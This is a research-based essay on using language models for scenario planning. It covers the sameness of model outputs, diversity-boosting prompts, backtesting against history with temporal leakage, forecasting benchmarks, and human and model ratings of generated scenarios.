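GPT's shallow recessions could be a quirk of one model. Other experiments suggest that models often repeat themselves and each other, although researchers disagree about how much. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 models. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

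Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison, because two answers to one question share a topic, length and style even if their ideas differ. They reanalysed data from Jiang and colleagues and found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but nobody had collected human answers to show whether they would vary more.

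Comparing texts can mislead planners about the diversity of a scenario set. Two port scenarios with different causes could have a similarity score of 0.7 because both are about containers, and two with the same cause could score lower because one is longer. Scenario Diversity Analysis avoids this problem by comparing drivers and their states.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for a single word, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of all the answers. Oak accounted for 95 per cent of the trees. Parikh could compare the models with surveys of American students from around 2004 in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers,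 against 36 per cent of the students' first answers. The models rarely gave the answers that people often give second. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of students, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

The stakes are higher in planning a port than in naming trees, but listing drivers is a similar task because the model has to pick a few items from many reasonable ones. If each of three models has a 30 per cent chance of listing the shipping route, and their lists are independent, the chance that at least one includes it is 66 per cent. If the models tend to make the same choices, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from almost the same distribution.

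Turning on reasoning may not make a model's answers less conventional. Of 25 models that allow reasoning to be turned off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Switching languages may not help either. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same kind of sameness in general across 13 languages and 23 models.

### Why training narrows the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the problem to the people who rate answers during training. Using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to prefer the more typical wording. Training on such preferences exaggerates whatever was already common. If several answers are equally good, their model gives:

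p(after) ∝ p(before)^γ, with γ greater than 1

For example, before this training a model might attribute an empty port to a trade slump 60 per cent of the time, a rival port 30 per cent and a moved shipping route 10 per cent. If γ is 2, squaring these shares and rescaling them gives 78, 20 and 2 per cent. In fifty drafts, the moved route would appear about once instead of five times.

It is less clear when in training models lose diversity. Zhang and colleagues found that preference training cut the diversity of one model family's poems from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent on their measure. Parikh tested one-word answers and found the largest drop earlier, when developers train a model on example answers. In one model, the share of answers matching the most common choice rose from 23 to 54 per cent at that stage and barely changed afterwards. Both accounts imply that the rarer answers are still in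 the model, and that a different request might bring them out.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five stories at once, each with its probability, instead of asking for one story fifty times. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct requests. Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

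| Task | One answer per request | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. For stories, which are closest to scenarios, the list made no difference and the probabilities added 0.3 points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all the answers at once. It tested simple questions with many correct answers and allowed up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the correct answers with the plain prompt and 87 per cent when it also gave probabilities, while Llama 8B covered 92 and 94 per cent. These results support asking for all the scenarios in one request and treating the probabilities as optional.

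Zhang and colleagues found that the method increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in large models as in small ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested it on a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 46 of 100 tests every probability the model gave was zero.

Planners shouldn't use these probabilities as forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for American states with probabilities, the numbers closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large body of training text. For the port, a 5 per cent probability of an unsafe strait may likewise reflect how often people write about unsafe straits. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models also fail to draw from distributions they can state correctly. If a team wants a random selection from a model's list, it should use an ordinary random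 number generator.

A prompt can ask only for answers with a probability below 10 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave more diverse output. The port's team could use a low threshold to look for neglected futures. But different models often give the same unusual answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent were rambutan. Companies that ask for an unlikely disruption to shipping may likewise all receive the same one.

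### Separating the causes before writing

Rewording a request may change the style of the answers more than the substance. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new phrasings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. With the best phrasing, a measure of how many directions the answers spread in nearly tripled across the 15 models. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, though the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. A port team that asks for "bold, surprising scenarios" could likewise get more colourful accounts of the same trade slump.

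Other methods make the model decide what to say before it writes the full answer. In *Intent Factored Generation*, the model first produces a few keywords or a short summary, with more randomness than usual, and then uses that to write the answer. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, which improved coverage by up to five times on questions with many correct answers. Scenario planners do something similar when they use the axes of a workshop grid to divide the possible futures before anyone writes a story. For the port, the model could write one scenario each for futures in which demand falls, a rival takes the traffic, the route moves or new rules make the terminal too expensive.

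Researchers can easily measure coverage in these experiments because they know all the correct answers. No one has a complete list of a port's possible futures, so a fivefold improvement on quiz questions does not imply a fivefold improvement in scenarios. Asking for more scenarios also has limits. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods designed to diversify a small set of answers start to produce repeats when users keep asking for more.

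Soleimani's experiment gives more direct evidence for separating the causes, because a person wrote its 30 prompts by hand and each prompt's scenarios form a group. On a combined measure of growth, inflation and interest rates, GPT's scenarios for one country were on average 2.9 to 3.7 points apart when they came from different prompts, while scenarios for different countries from the same prompt were only about 1.6 points apart. Most of the variety therefore came from the person who wrote the prompts. Soleimani warns that if many institutions use similar prompts, their scenario libraries may converge, even if the stories sound different. If ten banks lending to the port bought the same set of prompts, and none of the prompts covered shipping routes, all ten would probably approve the loan without considering a scenario about shipping routes.

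## Tests against history

A bank that lends to the port without a scenario about shipping routes may not learn for decades whether the omission mattered. A test against history avoids the wait by starting from a past date. Researchers build a set of scenarios using only what people knew by that date, then check whether the set includes what happened next. For example, the port's team could start from 1996, write scenarios up to 2026 and compare them with thirty years of shipping records.

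### What counts as a pass

A set that lists every possible future always passes this test but is useless to planners. Researchers therefore have to report how large the set is, how many of its scenarios did not happen, and which events it left out. Some scenarios are expected not to happen, because planners want several futures and at most one can come true in full. But each extra scenario makes a match more likely, so a pass means little without a comparison, such as how often a random set of the same size would have passed.

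Researchers also need to define what counts as a match before they look at the outcome, because a vague scenario such as "trade tensions rise" would fit almost any decade. A scenario can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. It might predict that a port will lose traffic because trade slumps, when the traffic actually falls because ships change route. The traffic figures would match, but the port's owner would have prepared for the wrong problem.

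### How Polyscene builds its set

Polyscene, the planning program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, has been tested this way. It contains no language model. An analyst gives it a list of possible events, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes. The analyst also specifies what each actor wants and the facts at the starting date. A scenario is a chain of events that begins from those facts, limited to five events in these tests.

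The program searches for chains that satisfy the five criteria for good scenarios, which Abdelwahed and colleagues turned into rules.

| Criterion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Incompatible facts never hold at the same time |
| Plausibility | Every actor's move serves its aims, answers a move against it or prepares a move that does, and the events connect into one story |
| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about ends differently from how it began |
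| Challenge | The drivers do not all end as the organisation expects |
| Differentiation | The program keeps one chain for each combination of driver values at the end |

The plausibility rule depends on what the analyst writes down. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, the program accepts a story in which war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the oil cartel imposes an embargo. If the analyst had not recorded that the cartel wants an embargo, the program would have rejected the story as implausible.

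### Three wars among six countries

For the main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues set the date at 1 January 2021 and chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They defined 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks, and took the starting relations mostly from a database that automatically codes world news. At the start, no two countries were at war. Iran was hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States. Russia's relations with Israel, Ukraine and the United States were tense, as were China's with the United States. The other eight pairs were neutral.

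Each driver was whether one of the 15 pairs was at war. With five events, the program produced eight scenarios, and five pairs were at war in at least one of them. The table compares each single-war scenario with events up to 1 January 2026.

| Pair | How the war starts in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes | They exchanged strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel struck Iran again in June 2025 |
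| Iran and the United States | Iran masses forces and strikes | The United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran fired missiles at an American base |
| Russia and Ukraine | Ukraine resists Russian demands, appeals to Iran and threatens Russia, which masses forces and attacks | Russia massed forces in 2021 and invaded in February 2022 |
| Iran and Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes | No war |
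| Russia and the United States | Russia imposes sanctions and makes a threat, and the United States masses forces and strikes | No war |

The set of five pairs included all three wars that broke out. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three about 2 per cent of the time (66 of 3,003 possible selections). But all three wars were among the seven pairs that the news data already marked as hostile or tense, and five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three wars 29 per cent of the time. Much of the success therefore came from the starting data, which a planner could have read without the program.

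Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the event model after the wars. They used news from before the starting date and set their thresholds on weeks in 2020, which limits the hindsight in the data. But they chose the six countries, the event types and the rules knowing what had happened, and the six include every country in the three wars. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

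The score also depends on what counts as a match. By June 2025 all three wars were under way at once, but no scenario in the set includes all three. One scenario includes both Iran's war with Israel and its war with the United States, but none combines either with the war in Ukraine. Raising the budget to seven events gives 11 scenarios, one of which combines the Ukraine war with the war between Iran and the United States. Lowering it to four events leaves five scenarios, one for each pair in the table, and each of the three wars still appears in at least one of them.

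The definition of war matters too. The comparison with history counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, but the starting position treated a pair as at war only if the news database recorded at least 280 uses of force in each direction within a week.

### The production stops that the Suez set missed

Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the same program on four shipping routes. The Suez Canal question was about a European manufacturer that ships parts from Asia. Three yes-or-no drivers distinguished the possible futures: whether the canal was closed at the end, whether container lines had diverted, and whether the manufacturer had stopped a production line. The program returned three scenarios, shown in the first three rows below.

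| Canal closed | Lines diverted | Production stopped | In the set | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Lines avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Did not happen |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 |

The first row does not count as a success, because Abdelwahed and colleagues had used the *Ever Given* accident to set the program's threshold for a closed canal. That leaves one success and one miss, and the missed outcome would have cost a manufacturer the most.

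The program missed the production stop because it was limited to five events, and a production line can stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could produce a stop but would make the program take longer to run. However, the Suez search took 0.07 seconds, and limits of six and seven events still gave three outcomes. The bigger problem seems to be that the event model treats every late delivery as one event, however long the delay, so a single delay of several weeks cannot empty the stock.

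The successful scenario also had the wrong cause. It has ships diverting because of a canal blockage that the authorities later clear, when they actually diverted to avoid attacks. The event list includes attacks on ships, but the program keeps only one chain for each outcome. A port owner would respond very differently to a blockage that lasts days and a diversion that lasts years.

The program returned 12 scenarios, three for each of the four routes. One scenario each for Suez, the Panama Canal and the port of Baltimore counted as a success, but none of the three for the Strait of Hormuz had happened by the start of 2026. Three drivers allow only seven outcomes besides "nothing changes", so a random set of three would include any given outcome 43 per cent of the time. These results are therefore weaker evidence than those for the wars.

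### Scenarios published before the outcome

Hindsight cannot affect a scenario published before the events it describes. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins described two paths for US energy use in *Foreign Affairs*. Use would reach roughly 160 quadrillion British thermal units in 2000 if existing policies continued, or about 95 quadrillion with much greater efficiency. Actual use was about 99 quadrillion.

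In 2002, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed long-range forecasts of how much energy the United States would use in 2000 and reported that most had been too high. The forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil shocks.

Lovins was right about total energy use, but renewable energy grew far more slowly than on his second path. His scenario would have been a good reason to avoid building too many power stations but a poor reason to invest in solar power. People remember Lovins partly because he came close, so his success is weak evidence of how often such scenarios succeed.

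Checking whole sets of scenarios avoids that selection. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2021) compared four generations of scenarios used by the United Nations' climate panel with carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2018. Actual emissions were close to the medium scenarios in each generation, so a single middle forecast would also have passed this test. The scenarios were less accurate on renewable and nuclear energy, where an investor choosing between kinds of power station would have needed accuracy.

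### Why language models know too much

Language models have been writing scenarios for only a few years, so nobody can yet compare those scenarios with thirty years of events. Researchers could ask a current model to write as if it were 1996, but its training text describes much of what happened afterward. This problem is called leakage, which means that a test includes information about the outcome it is meant to exclude.

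The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything that happened after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

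Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of their advantage on the older questions. The instruction removed 91 per cent of it on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics.

Newer questions might be harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for both, their scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21.

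Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. When asked to reason step by step, models trained to reason kept a larger advantage than the others (0.097 against 0.067), although 99 per cent of their written reasoning mentioned nothing after the date. If a language model repeated the six-country test today, its scenarios would probably include Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and nobody could tell whether that came from judgement or memory.

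Even a faint memory can distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The share of the Brier score that disappears is then:

w(2 − w)

For example, suppose a forecast made in 2021 without hindsight gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 20 per cent chance, which scores 0.64 once the invasion happens. If w is 0.3, the forecast rises to 44 per cent and the score falls to about 0.31, so even a weak memory of the outcome roughly halves the error. Under Zhang and Stadie's model, the effect is largest for events that surprised forecasters and received a lot of coverage, which are the events a test of scenarios most needs to include.

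### Keeping the outcome out

A web search can reveal an event's outcome even if it returns only pages dated before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, that returned a page explaining how the Electoral College works. That topic has little to do with the date except for the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Question writers can also leak the outcome. After a company closes, the press writes less about it, so someone writing questions from later articles is less likely to ask about its future. Polyscene's choice of countries carries a similar risk.

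Some researchers try to limit the model to evidence from before the forecast date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that splits a forecast's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each and keeps only those it can verify. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models to select evidence from before that date, which cut leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent on tasks such as ranking shares and predicting court rulings. Both approaches reduce leakage, but the model's training data still covers later events. The model could still select the few statements that pointed to the invasion from thousands of true ones made in 2020.

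The safest method is to ask only about events after the training data ends. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, wrote 287 yes-or-no questions dated 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. The models could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as live web pages approved by a second language model. The second model was not given the question or the answer, and it withheld 16 per cent of the pages. Even so, the researchers wrote some of the questions after the outcomes were available.

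Zhang and Stadie instead estimate how much leakage has inflated a score. A common check for leakage compares a model's results before and after its training cutoff. When they applied it to five models, using questions that none could have memorised, it wrongly flagged four, because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. In tests, their methods detected deliberately planted leakage and found none in clean models.

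A thirty-year test is still difficult. So far, questions dated after a model's training cutoff look only months ahead. A model trained only on text from before 1996 would avoid leakage, but it would contain far less knowledge than the model the port would use, so its results might not apply to that model. The port's team can at least save today's scenario sets with their dates, prompts and model versions so that a later team can test them without leakage.

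### Forecasts over a few months

Researchers know much more about how well models answer short-range questions. Epoch AI notes that leakage cannot affect ForecastBench, a public test, because it asks about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the best AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

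Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of superforecasters, collected their objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They argue that the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions from the models', so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. They also note that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps, and that with many systems entering, one may beat the human score by luck. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledges that the human baseline is old and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

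A direct contest gives similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Wang and colleagues found that the best systems matched market prices on the 54 questions that had one. Over all 287 questions, though, even the best system's squared error was only about 31 per cent lower than that of always answering 50 per cent.

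These are strong results for short-range forecasting, but in every case somebody had already written the question. A forecaster who is asked whether container lines will avoid the Red Sea does not have to think of that possibility. The port's scenario set failed at that earlier step, because nobody listed the shipping route.

Scenarios also include conditional steps, such as whether shipping lines would change route if a strait became unsafe. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters.

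### Growth that breaks after more than a year

The evidence beyond one year is thinner and less encouraging. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on series of numbers that rose faster and faster until the trend broke. In one test, the models received house prices in 19 American cities up to December 2005, shortly before the market collapsed, and made forecasts up to 36 months ahead. Another test used 12 episodes of extreme inflation, with forecasts 12 to 48 months ahead. Each forecast was a range rather than a single number.

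Across 30 models, the more capable ones gave worse forecasts. The correlation between general ability and accuracy was −0.67 for house prices at 36 months and −0.59 for inflation. The stronger models detected the accelerating growth and raised the top of their forecast range to match, so their errors were larger when the growth stopped. In a control test with steady growth and a similar drop, the more capable models did better.

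Merrill and colleagues chose these series because the trend had broken, so their results exaggerate how often the problem would arise. However, they found the same pattern in American measles data from 1928 to 1962, where they used every season with enough records. Those forecasts covered only weeks. Leakage is an unlikely explanation, since remembering the collapse would have helped the models.

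Identifying the data in the prompt largely removed the problem for house prices, perhaps because the models could then draw on training data about the crash, but it made no difference for extreme inflation. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

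Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether a value would pass a threshold, the more capable models looked better. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 that require a range as the answer.

For the port, the "strong trade" scenario carries this risk. If traffic had recently grown by 8 per cent a year, extending that rate for thirty years would multiply traffic by about ten. The team should ask what could stop the growth and write a separate scenario in which that happens.

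Forecasts can also be too low. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. His example is that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Lowering every growth rate would therefore be a poor correction. A port whose costs depend on automation needs one scenario in which AI progress stalls and another in which it is faster than every forecast.

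## What readers' ratings show about generated scenarios

Readers can rate a model's scenario for 2056 today. Researchers have collected such ratings from paid volunteers, foresight experts and workshop participants, and the scores are mostly good. A good score shows that a scenario convinced or interested its readers, but it is harder to tell whether the scenario would help them choose an investment.

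### Stories set five years ahead

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write roughly 300-word stories about harms that generative AI might cause in the American news business by 2029. In one, a young journalist sees her employer's AI report a thriving job market while her brother cannot find work. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a European law on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Two of the researchers removed stories that did not depict the harm named in the prompt, which left 117 pairs.

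Six of the 234 raters, all living in the United States, rated each pair of stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility, with stories about jobs scoring highest at 4.17 and stories about copyright scoring 3.67. The rewritten versions scored only 0.03 lower on plausibility, although raters judged their harms 0.38 points less severe. Readers evidently noticed the difference between the two futures and found both believable. Scenario planners want a set of different but believable futures, but such similar plausibility scores are little help in choosing between drafts.

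The study had no human-written stories for comparison, and its stories were set only five years ahead. Barnett and her co-authors suspected that stories set further ahead might read like science fiction and seem less plausible.

The raters also barely agreed with each other. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, put the agreement among the 2024 raters at 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. If this figure behaves like a standard reliability measure, the average of n raters has a reliability of:

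0.07n / (1 + 0.07(n − 1))

With six raters per story, the reliability of a story's average score is 0.31, so most of the difference between two stories' scores comes from who happened to read them. The overall average of 3.94 is still fairly precise because it rests on about 700 ratings. For the 2026 study, the researchers recruited 109 new people to rate 18 of the stories. That gave each story about 36 readers, which would raise the reliability to 0.73. If a port's six-person strategy team scores its own drafts, a half-point gap between two drafts is weak evidence that one is better.

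### Telling models from people

*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, first presented at a conference in 2023, included human writing. Its author, Diana Kozachek, took scenarios from reports by public institutions and condensed each to about a sentence. She then showed 42 specialists in foresight, AI or language processing a random mixture of these and sentences from the three models, without saying which was which.

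The specialists judged the human sentences to be human work about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for GPT-3's sentences and 55 per cent for GPT-3.5's. Kozachek concluded that experts cannot tell the difference. But if the specialists had been guessing, they should have rated the human sentences as human about as often as the others. Something made the human sentences look artificial, perhaps the condensing. A single sentence also has no room for the chain of causes that makes a scenario useful, so these ratings are weak evidence about full narratives.

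### Debate in the workshop

In *The Time Machine*, Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) asked whether a generated scenario gives a group something to talk about. In six workshops of about three hours, 222 professionals, most of them from health and public services, worked in small groups. Each group wrote a hypothesis about the future and picked up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and GPT-4 turned these into a scenario. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the scenario had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas.

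| Workshop topic | Scenarios | Generated debate | Contributed new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education services | 32 | 47% | 52% |
| Managing natural resources | 42 | 94% | 71% |
| Inequality | 26 | 73% | 50% |
| Problems of the health system | 35 | 84% | 79% |
| Digital health services for the elderly | 52 | 77% | 69% |
| Reversing poor health outcomes | 11 | 82% | 100% |

Weighted by the number of scenarios, about 77 per cent of the answers on debate and 68 per cent of those on new ideas were positive. The team revised its prompt after each of the first two workshops, but the ratings did not rise with every revision. The score for debate was highest in the second workshop, with environmentalists and politicians, and lower in the third, which used the final prompt. The audience and the topic probably mattered at least as much as the prompt's wording.

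Every answer on new ideas was positive in the last workshop, but clinical staff had supplied their own proposed interventions as hypotheses there. Some of the new ideas may therefore have been the staff's own. No group discussed its hypothesis without GPT-4's help, so the study cannot separate the effect of the scenario from that of three hours of conversation. The people running the workshops had also built the tool, which may have led participants to rate it more generously.

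Participants' comments were less favorable than the percentages. They noticed a bias towards optimism about technology, and many preferred scenarios that looked no more than five to ten years ahead. The researchers added settings for location and optimism, with mixed results. They had chosen not to have the tool look for rare, severe shocks, although a group could include one in its hypothesis.

### How carefully people write scenarios

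It is fairer to compare model-written scenarios with the ones that organisations publish in a hurry than with the best workshop in the literature. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, gathered 213 such scenarios from the first half of 2020, before chatbots could have written them. Two raters who did not know the researchers' hypotheses coded each one against a checklist and settled their differences by discussion.

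Consultants, journalists and others with no connection to the people affected wrote 77 per cent of the 213 scenarios. Decision makers from the affected organisations took part in only 25. About 66 per cent of the scenarios addressed a general audience, 83 per cent were simple (a paragraph, a few bullet points or a trend with little narrative), and 85 per cent described one moment rather than a sequence of events. The most common set had three scenarios, typically a worst case, a best case and a neutral case. Only 16 of the 43 publications included advice on what to do.

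Planners complain of these same faults in the output of a single prompt, and the three trade scenarios for the port would have looked normal in this collection. Participation seems to make scenarios more relevant. The most frequent words in the Economist Intelligence Unit's 48 scenarios included "countries", "global" and "economy", while those in the scenarios that the shipping consultancy Drewry wrote after talking to Chinese port operators included "container", "port" and "carrier". Word counts measure subject matter rather than insight, but a port owner could at least recognise their business in Drewry's scenarios.

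Crawford and Wright's percentages cannot be compared with the 3.94 from Barnett's raters, because Crawford and Wright's coders followed a checklist while Barnett's raters gave their impressions. Applying the same checklist to both kinds of text would be a fairer comparison than any of the studies above. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) added creativity to the usual criteria in a more recent checklist for crisis management scenarios, *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, and tested how far scholars and practitioners agreed when using it.

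### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Ratings of plausibility have a deeper problem, which psychologists found long before language models. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a set of experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In the best known, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of respondents chose the second. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general:

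P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario planning. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, so adding a cause more than tripled the estimate.

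The port's fourth scenario has the same structure. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of attacks in the strait, and the lines then have a 50 per cent chance of diverting, a 40 per cent chance of buying a stake in a distant terminal, and an 80 per cent chance of staying away after the strait reopens.

| Story so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attacks in the strait | 30% |
| ... and the lines divert | 15% |
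| ... and they buy a stake in a terminal | 6% |
| ... and they stay away for good | 4.8% |

The team added the terminal purchase to answer an objection, and it made the story more convincing. But a permanent diversion with a terminal purchase can't be more probable than a permanent diversion with or without one.

Language models make this problem worse because they make detail easy to add. Names, dates, motives and quotations can make a draft feel more real, but each extra event makes the whole scenario less probable. Barnett and colleagues defined plausibility for their raters as "being reasonable to conclude something may happen", which many readers would take as a question about likelihood. Their stories had characters, settings and plots, and nobody rated a bare list of the same events. Some of the 3.94 may therefore reflect the storytelling, though the study can't show how much.

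Planners can reasonably reply that a scenario need only be possible. Any detailed account of the next thirty years will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so its exact probability is close to zero and doesn't matter. The details are meant to help the port's owner work out how losing a shipping route would affect income, staffing and debt. They can also correct an error, since an owner who had never thought of a terminal purchase was probably underestimating the chance of a lasting diversion and should raise that estimate after reading the story.

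Readers' ratings become a problem when a team uses them to choose scenarios. If the team asks a model for thirty drafts and keeps the three that readers find most plausible, it will favour the best-told and most familiar stories. A simple precaution is to have readers rate a plain list of the events first, then rate the full narrative. If a scenario's score jumps after they read the narrative, the team can attribute the increase to the prose.

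### Models as raters

Most teams don't have enough readers to rate thousands of drafts, so researchers increasingly give the job to another model. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) compared human and model raters in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They had GPT-4o-mini write 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents help with or take over particular tasks at work. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios about their own occupation, giving 450 ratings of about 100 different scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated all of them.

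| Average score out of 5 | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The model rated the scenarios as more plausible than the workers did, and much less original. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns from its large body of training text. That explanation is reasonable, but it points to a problem with using the model as a judge. A judge that rates familiar things as plausible will mark down the neglected futures that a scenario set most needs. The model's low originality score may also be wrong for a planner, because a risk that is commonplace on the internet can still be new to the managers of a particular port.

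La Malfa and colleagues checked the judge by having GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score, but for plausibility their scores fell in the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the average score was 4.81 and nearly every scenario was in the positive band. Two judges that approved of everything would agree just as often.

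A better test is whether a model ranks scenarios as people do. In their 2026 study, Barnett and colleagues needed ratings for far more stories than people could read, since the policy options for one harm allowed about two billion combinations. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to imagine five judges, including a venture capitalist, a worried parent and a professor, and kept the combination of judges that best matched human scores. On the 18 stories with many human readers, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude (how many people the harm would affect) and 0.62 for plausibility. The model's plausibility scores therefore accounted for about 38 per cent (0.62 squared) of the variation in the human averages. With only 18 stories, the true correlation for plausibility could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

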